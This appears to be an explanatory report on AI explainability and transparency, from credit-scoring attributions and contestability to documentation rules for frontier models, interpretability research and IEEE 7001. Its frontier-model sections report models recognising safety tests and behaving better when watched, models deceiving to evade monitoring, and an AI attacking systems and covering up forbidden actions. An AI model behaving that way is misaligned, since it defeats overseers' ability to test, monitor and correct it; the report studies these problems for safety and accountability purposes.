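It subtracts another 10 points if income is below €30,000 and debt is above €5,000, and it approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with an income of €28,000 and a debt of €8,000 scores 40 + 28 − 16 − 10 = 42, so the lender refuses the loan.

To attribute the refusal, the lender needs someone to compare the applicant with. Suppose a typical applicant has an income of €36,000 and a debt of €2,000, which gives a score of 72. The task is to divide the gap of 30 points between the two inputs. The lender first scores every combination of the two people's figures:

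| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical, €36,000 | Typical, €2,000 | 72 |
| Applicant's, €28,000 | Typical, €2,000 | 64 |
| Typical, €36,000 | Applicant's, €8,000 | 60 |
| Applicant's, €28,000 | Applicant's, €8,000 | 42 |

Changing income from the typical figure to the applicant's costs 8 points if debt is still typical. It costs 18 if debt has already changed, because the extra penalty then takes effect. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

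- Income: (−8 − 18) / 2 = −13
- Debt: (−12 − 22) / 2 = −17
- Total: −13 − 17 = −30

The lender could now tell the applicant that debt was the main reason. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations to score, so software approximates the calculation. It also usually averages over many comparison applicants instead of using one.

### Conflicting reasons for the same refusal

The result depends on the comparison the lender chooses. If the lender instead uses a typical approved applicant, with an income of €46,000 and the same €2,000 of debt, the gap is 40 points. Income now accounts for (−18 − 28) / 2 = −23, and debt still accounts for −17. Income is now the main reason, although the applicant, the model and the method are the same and both calculations are correct.

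LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, gives a third answer. If it samples only incomes and debts very close to the applicant's, the extra penalty stays the same, and the simple model adds one point for each €1,000 of income and subtracts two for each €1,000 of debt.

| Explanation | Income | Debt | Apparent main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, typical applicant | −13 | −17 | Debt |
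| Shapley values, typical approved applicant | −23 | −17 | Income |
| LIME | +1 per €1,000 | −2 per €1,000 | Debt, euro for euro |

The applicant needs only €2,000 more income to gain the missing eight points, because the extra penalty disappears at €30,000 and the score jumps to 54. An applicant who relied on LIME would expect to need €8,000 more. The Shapley values don't reveal the jump either. Günther and colleagues note that such interactions between inputs limit what SHAP can show.

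This example uses an invented model, so it can't show how often real lenders' explanations conflict, but research on real methods gives similar grounds for caution. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements from several fields of European law and concluded that current methods don't fully satisfy them, especially on correctness and estimates of confidence. Tests that might identify the most faithful explanation can also conflict, which is the subject of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

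A lender that knew its debt records were unreliable could exploit this freedom by choosing the comparison that makes income look decisive, and every number in its explanation would be correct. A dishonest developer could also manipulate the model itself. The two middle rows of the first table combine an applicant's details with someone else's, and the result may not resemble any real customer. The developer could program the model to recognise such mixtures and score them by a harmless rule, so that the attributions mostly reflect that rule while the model scores real applicants by a different one. Programming a model this way takes skill, but any lender can pick a convenient comparison, and an applicant would find it very hard to prove that the choice was wrong.

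### Whether an explanation can expose a wrong decision

Even a perfectly accurate attribution may not help the person who receives it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2017 argument by Edwards and Veale that an attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest or correct the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formalizes a similar concern mathematically.

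They call a decision correct if it follows from the person's true chance of, say, repaying a loan, given the facts the lender considers and the risk it has chosen to accept. They then ask what someone can prove by combining an explanation with common sense. For example, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. They prove theorems for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, a method that finds conditions sufficient to determine the model's decision. The theorems assume that the person's common sense is right. Even then, a conflict between the explanation and common sense proves only that the model is wrong about some case similar to this person's, not necessarily their own.

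For example, the invented lender refuses our applicant at an income of €29,999 and approves at €30,000. If two people whose incomes differ by one euro deserve the same answer, one of these decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so finding one nearby is weak evidence. None of the theorems covers Shapley values, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue in a footnote that one variant is even less suitable because it depends on predictions for cases far from the person's own.

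They identify other evidence that would justify reversing a decision:

- Disagreement between equally good models. A lender could retrain its model 100 times, varying arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. If 60 versions refuse the applicant and 40 approve, at least 40 must be wrong, whichever answer is right. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer its own version, the chance that it is wrong is at least 40%.
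- Wrong data. The person shows that a correct entry would have changed the result.
- Evidence the model never considered. A student whom software accuses of cheating could produce dated drafts of the essay.

The second kind would have been the natural place for CK to start. The score she saw didn't match the one that apparently led to the refusal, so she needed the actual profile and the data behind it before an explanation of the weights. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the right of access covers that profile.

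The theorems follow from their assumptions, but they concern evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. Someone using Article 22 can begin by asking a human to review the decision, which requires much less evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for a challenge.

### "Approved if your income were €2,000 higher"

A counterfactual explanation does not require working out how much each factor contributed to the refusal. The invented lender could tell the applicant, "We would have approved you if your income were €2,000 higher." It could also say, "We would have approved you if your debt were €3,000 lower," because that change would also remove the extra penalty and raise the score to 58.

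*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes the advantages of counterfactual explanations. People without training can understand them, and they take little computation. A lender can provide them without disclosing its model, which also eases the conflict over trade secrets. They are also the only form of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested could be enough.

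The main weakness of a counterfactual explanation is that many counterfactuals are true at once, and the lender chooses which to give. In one of Huang and Grote's hypothetical cases, an employer's software rejects a man called Kenji. It would have accepted him if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The explanation about experience tells him how to do better next time, while the one about race could help him challenge the rejection, but an employer would have every reason to withhold it.

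Asking for every relevant counterfactual quickly becomes impractical. A model might reject a minority woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a minority man, but would have accepted as a white man. Ruling out discrimination on *k* characteristics with two values each therefore requires checking 2^*k* − 1 combinations, which is 7 for three characteristics and 63 for six.

Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank says it would have approved her with a ratio below a certain limit, she can see that hers is already lower and that something is wrong. If it says instead that it would have approved her with a larger deposit, she learns nothing about the error and may spend years saving. The bank would do better to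 show her its records and ask whether they are right.

### Enough to get a second look

Despite these weaknesses, Huang and Grote think counterfactuals can still help people contest decisions. By their standard, the information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, and an imperfect explanation can do that. Kenji's second counterfactual would give him good grounds to demand that someone reconsider his application, even though it wouldn't prove that the employer discriminates against a whole group.

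They would let people query the model themselves a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Kenji could then test his suspicion himself instead of hoping that the employer mentions it. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend limited "what-if" access, so the two papers largely agree on this remedy, though they set different standards of proof. Without the limit, someone could query the model enough times to reconstruct it, which is the kind of copying that Zhong and colleagues wanted to prevent.

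Górski cites earlier research in which lawyers who saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP were unsure what to make of it. Technical explanations, Górski argues, can become a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply on paper without telling people anything they can use. A bank should instead justify its decision much as a judge does, with the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them, and should not have to describe the activity of individual neurons in its model.

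A refused applicant could dispute a justification like that far more easily than a list of Shapley values, but a bank could also make one up more easily. It could write a persuasive argument for a refusal that its model produced for other reasons, but the Court requires an explanation of what the company actually did. A bank that adopted Górski's proposal would therefore still need technical methods, if only so that an auditor could check the written reasons against the model.

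The theorems and the case for counterfactuals both rest on reasoning. Neither paper tested whether people who receive explanations contest decisions more often or more successfully. A lender could test this by planting errors in sample files and counting how many volunteers spot them with each kind of explanation.

Cost also limits what a company can reasonably offer. CK's contract was worth €120 a year, so a case worker's time could easily cost more than the operator would earn from her. Showing applicants their data before the decision and asking them to correct any errors would cost far less.

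## What the documentation of frontier models says about interpretability

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Its developer can't list the inputs behind an output the way a credit agency can usually list those behind a refusal. The model generates text in response to almost any text, using billions of numbers, none of which an engineer chose by hand. Outsiders learn about it mainly from a model card, in which the developer describes the model, its tests and its limits, or a system card, which covers a whole product.

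Laws and purchasing rules now require much of the documentation of frontier models, but very little of it concerns interpretability. Most public evidence about how these models work internally comes from findings that a few developers chose to publish.

### Twenty words on architecture

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties separate from those for high-risk systems. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build products on the model. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all these providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few with the most advanced models.

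*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) describes three measures that signatories commit to and includes a form to help with the first. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has one item on architecture, with a recommended length of 20 words: "A general description of the model architecture, e.g. a transformer architecture."

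Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, so a provider could complete this item truthfully with a sentence that also fits most of its competitors' products. The German and British lists of interpretable model types at least separate decision trees from neural networks, but almost every model reported on this form would be a neural network.

The form has no item on interpretability. A provider doesn't have to report whether its staff can explain any of the model's outputs, which methods they tried or what they found. The nearest items concern the development process and include about 100 words to give "basic insight into how the model was designed", 400 on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main training choices.

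The form is better than most in that it specifies who receives each item. The possible recipients are the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities, and downstream providers, which build the model into their own products. All three can receive the sentence on architecture, but only the AI Office and national authorities can see the accounts of design and training, and only when the AI Office requests them. A company that builds hospital software on the model would learn that it is a transformer, but not why its developer designed it that way. The public has no right to see any part of the form.

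The code's safety and security chapter lists safety measures a provider could adopt, including emerging ways to achieve transparency into a model's written reasoning. Providers may choose other measures instead.

The form's lack of an interpretability field is easier to defend for a frontier model than it would be for a credit model. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how well anyone understands a frontier model, so providers would probably fill in such a field with vague answers like the one Aidoc gave on its model card. A field that required a method, a result and a known limit would be harder to answer vaguely, and a provider with nothing to report could write "none".

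### What US buyers and states require

The US government has its own documentation rules for the language models it buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), better known as memorandum M-26-04, requires agencies to check that a model meets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Department of Energy (2026) passed this requirement on to its purchasing staff in May 2026. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

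An agency must ask every vendor of a language model for an acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards; resources for users, such as tutorials; and a way for users to send feedback. The cards usually summarise training, risks and test scores. The agency can also request further information, such as the instructions the vendor builds into the model, the results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made.

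None of these items covers interpretability or architecture. The closest is an optional request for features that make the model cite sources or give "visibility into the provenance of the model's outputs". Such features could be more useful to an official than an account of the model's internal workings because, as with the apixaban alert, someone who can open the cited document can check the claim without knowing how the model arrived at it.

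Vought also advises agencies, where practicable, not to make vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that training produces. This protects trade secrets and probably keeps more vendors in the market. But Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods require direct access to the weights and the model's internal activity. An agency that follows the advice will therefore have to accept the developer's account of the model's internals or find an outside evaluator with better access.

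Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report anything about interpretability. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering basic facts such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the role of outside evaluators. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

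| Document | Architecture | Interpretability | Main subject | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's form | About 20 words | Nothing | Design, data, computing power and energy | Authorities on request; some items go to downstream providers |
| Vought's memorandum | Nothing | Nothing | Use, risks, test scores and bias | The agency buying the model |
| SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Intended uses and catastrophic risk | The public |
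| RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing | Safety frameworks and incidents | The public and the state |

So none of the four texts requires a developer to state whether its model is interpretable, yes or no. The complaint against them is that they omit interpretability.

SB 53 could still affect what developers write about interpretability. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, with an exception for statements made in good faith. A developer that announced it had examined its model's internal activity and found no tendency to deceive would need reasonable grounds for the claim. Critical safety incidents under the law also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A developer investigating such an incident would have good reason to examine the model's internal activity.

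### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on how much they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, used 100 indicators, each a question about one kind of disclosure. Examples are whether a developer discloses the size of its training data, the energy it used, and the outside bodies that tested the model before release. Every indicator comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. A company gets one point or none, and the points add up:

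score = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀₀, where each *x* is 0 or 1

This uses yes-or-no answers much better than Canada's difficulty question does. Each indicator covers a narrow matter and has published criteria, and the researchers look for evidence before awarding a point. Together, the hundred answers produce a graded result. The weakness is that every point counts equally, so disclosing how much water training used earns as much as disclosing whether test questions had leaked into the training data. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed whether such leaks had occurred.

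The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy. The group of companies also changed. But some companies withdrew information they had once published. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

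The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its score. Companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher. Six companies, including Anthropic, did not prepare one, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

None of the 100 indicators is about interpretability. One covers whether the developer publicly describes the model's architecture in detail, and another concerns "intermediate tokens", which would include the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A developer could presumably earn a point for risk evaluation by publishing an interpretability test, but an ordinary test would earn it too. IBM's score of 95 is therefore good evidence that outsiders can find out how IBM built its model, but no evidence that IBM or anyone else understands how the model produces an answer.

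Rishi Bommasani worked on both the index and the EU's transparency chapter, which may help explain why the two cover similar topics. A future edition of the index could fill the gap with a yes-or-no indicator that awards a point if the developer publishes at least one investigation of the model's internal workings, including the method, a control and the known limits. A company couldn't earn that point just by naming an architecture.

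### What Anthropic found inside two of its models

The interpretability findings that developers volunteer usually answer a narrow question about one behaviour. Two investigations by Anthropic address the concern that a model may behave well in safety tests because it has recognised them as tests. If so, good results would be weak evidence of how it behaves with real users.

The first appeared in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The model did well in tests for misbehaviour but sometimes remarked that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal signals that accompanied this recognition. One way to find such a signal is to record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, on two sets of prompts. One set looks like a test and the other looks like real use. The difference between the averages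 gives a direction:

*v* = average activation on test-like prompts − average activation on realistic prompts

During a safety test, researchers can then subtract some multiple of *v* from the activations, which should weaken the signal without changing most of the model's other processing. When Anthropic suppressed signals of this kind, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the test. Researchers could not have established this by counting how often the model mentioned being tested.

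The intervention makes this finding much stronger than a correlation would be, but the suppression may have been incomplete, in which case the real effect would be larger. Changing a model's activations can also damage its processing in general, so researchers need to compare the result with equally large changes in random directions. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a researcher from another laboratory described the work as an influential example of how to approach the field.

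The second investigation was part of Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method, which translates activations into ordinary text. It uses two further copies of the model. The first copy receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers, producing *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making the error small:

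error = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Suppose the activation were three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the second copy rebuilt them as (1.8, −0.9, 0.1). The error would be 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.21. A real activation has thousands of numbers. The second copy could hardly rebuild them from a description that left out most of what they encode, so the first copy has to put useful information into words.

When the researchers applied the method to Opus 4.6, the descriptions sometimes indicated that the model had recognised a test, even though it had not mentioned one in its output. The descriptions also helped the researchers diagnose other behaviour relevant to safety.

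A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a description is true. The two copies could come to share unusual meanings for some phrases, or a description could include an invented detail that doesn't harm the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or interpretable descriptions, though the descriptions did become more informative as training went on. They therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques. A disclosure that omitted those checks would deserve much less trust, because fluent descriptions of a model's "thoughts" can be what Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausible without being faithful.

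They also tested the method on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. AI agents had to find out what was wrong with the model. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the data that had caused the problem. This is useful evidence because the researchers knew the right answer in advance, which is never the case with a new commercial model.

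The team released its code and versions of the tool for popular open models, so outsiders could test whether the method gives reliable descriptions on those models. They couldn't repeat the findings about Opus 4.6 without Anthropic's cooperation, because the method needs activations that the company doesn't release.

### False discoveries

Even a finding that something is present can be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time identified regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions.

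The cause was a failure to correct for the number of comparisons. The same thing can happen in a language model. Suppose an analyst examines 10,000 internal signals, none of which has anything to do with deception, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The expected number of false discoveries is

10,000 × 0.05 = 500

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005. This removes nearly all the false discoveries, but also some real but weak ones.

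Méloux and colleagues report that several kinds of interpretability method, including feature attribution and even some that intervene on the model, can produce plausible explanations of a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They recommend that researchers test each finding against a specific alternative and report how uncertain it is. A developer preparing a system card could repeat its analysis on a randomly initialised copy of the model and publish both results. If the two looked alike, readers would know to ignore the finding.

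### Why absence is harder to show

A developer can show that a mechanism exists by finding it once with a suitable control, without understanding the rest of the model. If suppressing an internal signal reliably changes a behaviour, and random changes of the same size don't, the signal affects that behaviour.

A developer would have to rule out every form a mechanism could take to show that a model has none for a behaviour such as deceiving its users. The mechanism might be spread over many signals that look harmless separately, or respond only to a phrase no tester tried. The model might also have a second way of producing the same behaviour that takes over when researchers disable the first, so an intervention with no effect would be weak evidence that the disabled part was not involved.

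Some arithmetic shows how much a failed search is worth. Let *p* be the auditors' initial estimate of the chance that the model contains a dangerous mechanism, and *s* the chance that their method would detect it if it were there. If the method never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after they find nothing is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

| Chance beforehand | Detection rate | Chance after finding nothing |
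|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 60% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.6% |

A search that finds nothing can be reassuring, but only if the detection rate is high, and nobody knows the detection rate for a frontier model. Researchers can estimate it by planting faults in test models and counting how many an auditor finds, as the benchmark for Fraser-Taliente's method begins to do. But that estimate applies only to planted faults. A mechanism that emerged during ordinary training could be harder to find, and one that the auditors never imagined could be harder still.

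Ordinary testing has a related limit. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, its rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, that is 0.1%, or up to 1,000 cases in a million conversations. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which may not hold if the model can recognise tests.

Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. They conclude that alignment, the match between what a model pursues and what people want from it, "cannot be fully established without interpretability". This seems logically right, but it doesn't show that current interpretability methods are enough. If a developer wrote "we found no evidence of deceptive mechanisms", that would be a claim about its search, and readers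 could judge it only if the developer also reported where it looked, which methods it used, and how often it had found deliberately planted faults with those methods.

### What one laboratory thinks feasible

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to explain fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey says the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and tools that do this are the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

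One reason for the change is that Claude and other AI systems have done things nobody wanted, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then need to know why the model acted as it did. This is a local question about a past decision, of the kind Tomsett and colleagues associate with examiners, and answering it is much easier than explaining the whole model.

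Another reason is that developers can't count on reading a model's written reasoning, because its readability varies between models. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

An employee's account of Anthropic's own research deserves some caution, but this one mostly lowers expectations, which the company has little commercial reason to do. It also agrees with what a competitor decided a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Neither team has shown that full understanding is impossible, and other researchers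 may still achieve it, but describing any current frontier model as fully understood would contradict two of the groups best placed to know.

Their change of direction also affects what a documentation rule could sensibly require. A duty to explain the model as a whole would force developers to admit failure or exaggerate. The rule could instead require them to report which behaviours they investigated and how, which Anthropic already does in part. Smaller developers would find this harder. Orgad and colleagues note that these methods require a deep understanding of model internals and specialised software, so a rule covering every provider of a general-purpose model would need to accept "we did not investigate this" as an answer.

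### "Interpretable by design"

A vendor might reply that ordinary language models have this problem, but that it designed its own to be understandable from the start. Proto-lm made a similar claim for simple classification. A model that writes free text could use a concept bottleneck, which forces it to express its intermediate results as concepts that people have named. Orgad and colleagues list concept bottleneck models among the ways experts can gain direct control over a system.

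Consider an invented vendor whose model uses 5,000 named concepts. Fixed concepts rarely capture everything a language model needs, so the vendor also lets some information flow through an unnamed channel. The score for each possible next word is then

score = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₅₀₀₀*c*₅₀₀₀ + *r*

where each *c* is the strength of a concept, each *w* is its weight for that word, and *r* is the contribution of the unnamed channel. An insurer uses the model to draft replies to claims. At the point where the model must choose between "refuse" and "approve", only three concepts are active, and these are the contributions in favour of "refuse":

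| Source | Contribution to "refuse" |
|---|---|
| Concept: missing document | +0.9 |
| Concept: recent earlier claim | +0.4 |
| Concept: long-standing customer | −0.6 |
| Unnamed channel | −1.5 |
| Total | −0.8 |

The total is negative, so the model writes "approve". The three named concepts together favour refusal by 0.7, so an employee who looked only at them would expect the opposite answer. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that named concepts account for most of the contributions by size (1.9 out of 3.4, or 56%). Even if the percentage were much higher, the employee could still predict the wrong answer, since a small unnamed contribution can decide a close case.

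The names may also be misleading. A concept labelled "missing document" might respond to any message with an attachment, because people in the training data often attached files after someone complained they were missing. An employee would then read a sensible explanation unrelated to what actually caused the model's output.

A buyer could test each part of the claim separately.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that would support it |
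|---|---|
| The concepts determine the output | The vendor removes the unnamed channel, and few answers change |
| The names are accurate | People who didn't build the model label new texts, and the concepts respond to the texts those people chose |
| Changing a concept changes the output as expected | Turning a concept down has the predicted effect and few others, and works at least as well as a written instruction |
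| Users can understand the model | The insurer's staff predict its answers better with the concepts than without them |

The comparison with a written instruction matters because the simpler method may work as well. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, in which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods. If the insurer can get the same result by typing "do not refuse a claim only because a document is missing", it needs another reason to use the concepts, perhaps that they help an auditor find errors.

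A model that passed all four tests could fairly be called more interpretable than its competitors for those users and that kind of task. It would still lack simulatability, because nobody could keep 5,000 concepts in mind. The vendor also couldn't conclude that the model had no harmful mechanism, because one could be in the unnamed channel or arise from a combination of concepts that each look harmless.

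The buyer should also find out how much performance the model loses because of its design. Rudin's weaker rule would work well in reverse here, with the vendor reporting how its model compares with an ordinary language model on the insurer's own tasks. If a small insurer can request only one more result, it should probably choose the test that removes the unnamed channel, since the vendor can run it without recruiting anyone and a poor result would leave little reason to pay for the other three.

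## Standards that grade transparency by audience

The insurer in the last example could ask its vendor for four tests, but another buyer might choose different ones, making their results hard to compare. A standard with fixed levels would give them a common scale. The main attempt at one is IEEE 7001, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. An assessor using it grades a system separately for each of five audiences, whereas every reader of the 31 source attributes in US hospital software got the same ungraded list.

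IEEE published its standard for the transparency of autonomous systems on 4 March 2022, and anyone can read it for free (AI Standards Hub, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*). Winfield, Booth and colleagues helped write the draft and explained it in *IEEE P7001* (2021). The draft covers any system that can make decisions itself in response to data, such as a robot, a chatbot or a program that recommends loans. The drafters define transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's decisions, in a form that is meaningful to the person receiving it. This definition includes much of what other texts call interpretability.

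### Five audiences, each with its own scale

The audiences are users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most anyone could achieve). The table gives the levels for two audiences, taken from the drafters' shortened version for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
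|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
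| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log as well |

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) defines level 5 for users as a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's situation and what they need to know.

IEEE 7001 consists of yes-or-no questions, because an assessor decides each level by checking whether the required feature is demonstrably present. These questions are much better than Canada's because each covers a single feature for a single audience. The investigators' levels build on one another, but the users' levels don't, so a manufacturer can offer a simulation without a written manual. A user score therefore lists what is available, such as "1, 2".

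The drafters set level 1 at what well-designed systems already had or could easily add. Higher levels went beyond ordinary practice in 2021, when robots that could answer "why" and "what if" questions were still a research topic.

### Scoring a robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the scoring on RoboTED, a fictional toy bear with a chatbot, a Wi-Fi connection and cameras for eyes. An earlier risk assessment had found that the bear kept no log, which would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. Winfield and colleagues scored a redesigned version that had a data recorder.

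| Audience | Levels met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | A manual for parents on use, risks and security, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it starts or wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy safety certificate, with descriptions of the system and how the maker validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
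| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment they can read |

If someone tripped over the bear, an investigator could find out from the log when it crawled across the floor and what command it had just received, but not why its software decided to move, which would require level 4. Without the recorder, the bear would presumably have scored 0 for investigators, whatever its scores for everyone else.

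The user score is less informative because it combines parents and children. The assessment identified a risk that a child might come to believe the bear cares for them. The manual warns parents about this, but a five-year-old won't read it, so the bear's level 1 score mainly reflects what it offers parents.

A manufacturer can also use the levels to write a specification before building a product. In another fictional example, a company planning a vacuum cleaner for hospitals sets a target of level 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. For users and investigators, it also explains why it doesn't aim higher. Users, for instance, don't need a "why" function because the cleaner does only a few things and indicates them with lights and sounds. A hospital could ask for reasons like these in a tender, and could dispute them much more easily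 than a bare score.

IEEE 7001 can still be reduced to a yes-or-no requirement. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a robot with a printed manual and nothing else would pass. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that simply calling a system compliant "would be misleading" and want assessors to report the result for every audience. A purchasing form with only the question "IEEE 7001 compliant?" would omit nearly all of the assessor's findings.

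### What the levels leave out

The drafters list several gaps in the standard. It gives no detailed advice on how to build the required features, and some of its higher levels depend on techniques that weren't ready. The drafters sometimes struggled to predict what an audience would want transparency for, and therefore what to require. Explanations can make people overconfident, and can conflict with privacy, as when the bear's reasons reveal something about the child. The drafters also could not settle whether a system is transparent if someone can inspect all its parts but still not understand how it behaves as a whole, as is usually the case with a large neural network.

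None of the user levels above requires anyone to check that users understand what they receive. *A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education* (2022), which has three tiers of transparency for school software, does better. To reach the top tier, which is for teachers and parents, a company must test the system with sample users and explain its outputs in plain sentences.

Winikoff and colleagues identify a more serious omission in the draft's example of a medical diagnosis system. Doctors must be able to ask "why" and "what if" questions, but the assessment doesn't cover whether the answers match the system's actual reasons. It also leaves out how confident the system was and how far an explanation applies to other cases.

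Their own scoresheet covers all three. They applied it to ChatGPT, which they had asked to recommend activities for a visit to a city. The model answered a wide range of questions about its recommendations, but they found no information on any steps taken to make those answers reflect its real reasons, so they concluded that users couldn't rely on the answers. On a generous reading, the same chatbot would meet levels 3 and 4 for users under IEEE 7001. The requirement that information be honest should prevent this, but an assessor who only checks that the function exists would miss the problem.

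Winikoff and colleagues also chose not to divide their scoresheet by audience. They cite interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that people often adopt the viewpoint of roles other than their own. A nurse may be a user in the morning and help investigate an incident in the afternoon. This is a reason to let people see the scores for other audiences, but not a reason to merge the scores, since the nurse needs different information for each task. A practical limitation of the scoresheet is that only its designers have used it.

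### Who has adopted IEEE 7001

The drafters said they would consider the standard a success if people applied it to real systems and wrote versions for particular fields, such as health care or vehicles. There is little public sign of either. No manufacturer seems to have published the five scores for a commercial product, and no regulator seems to require them.

Researchers have used the standard in at least one experiment with people. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes a study in which a service robot followed the standard's specifications for users and the public in one group of conditions. In those conditions, the robot gave more and better information, supported by gestures and by signs in the room. Designers can therefore build the specifications into a robot that people interact with, but comparing a robot with and without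 such features can't establish whether people understand a level 3 robot better than a level 2 one.

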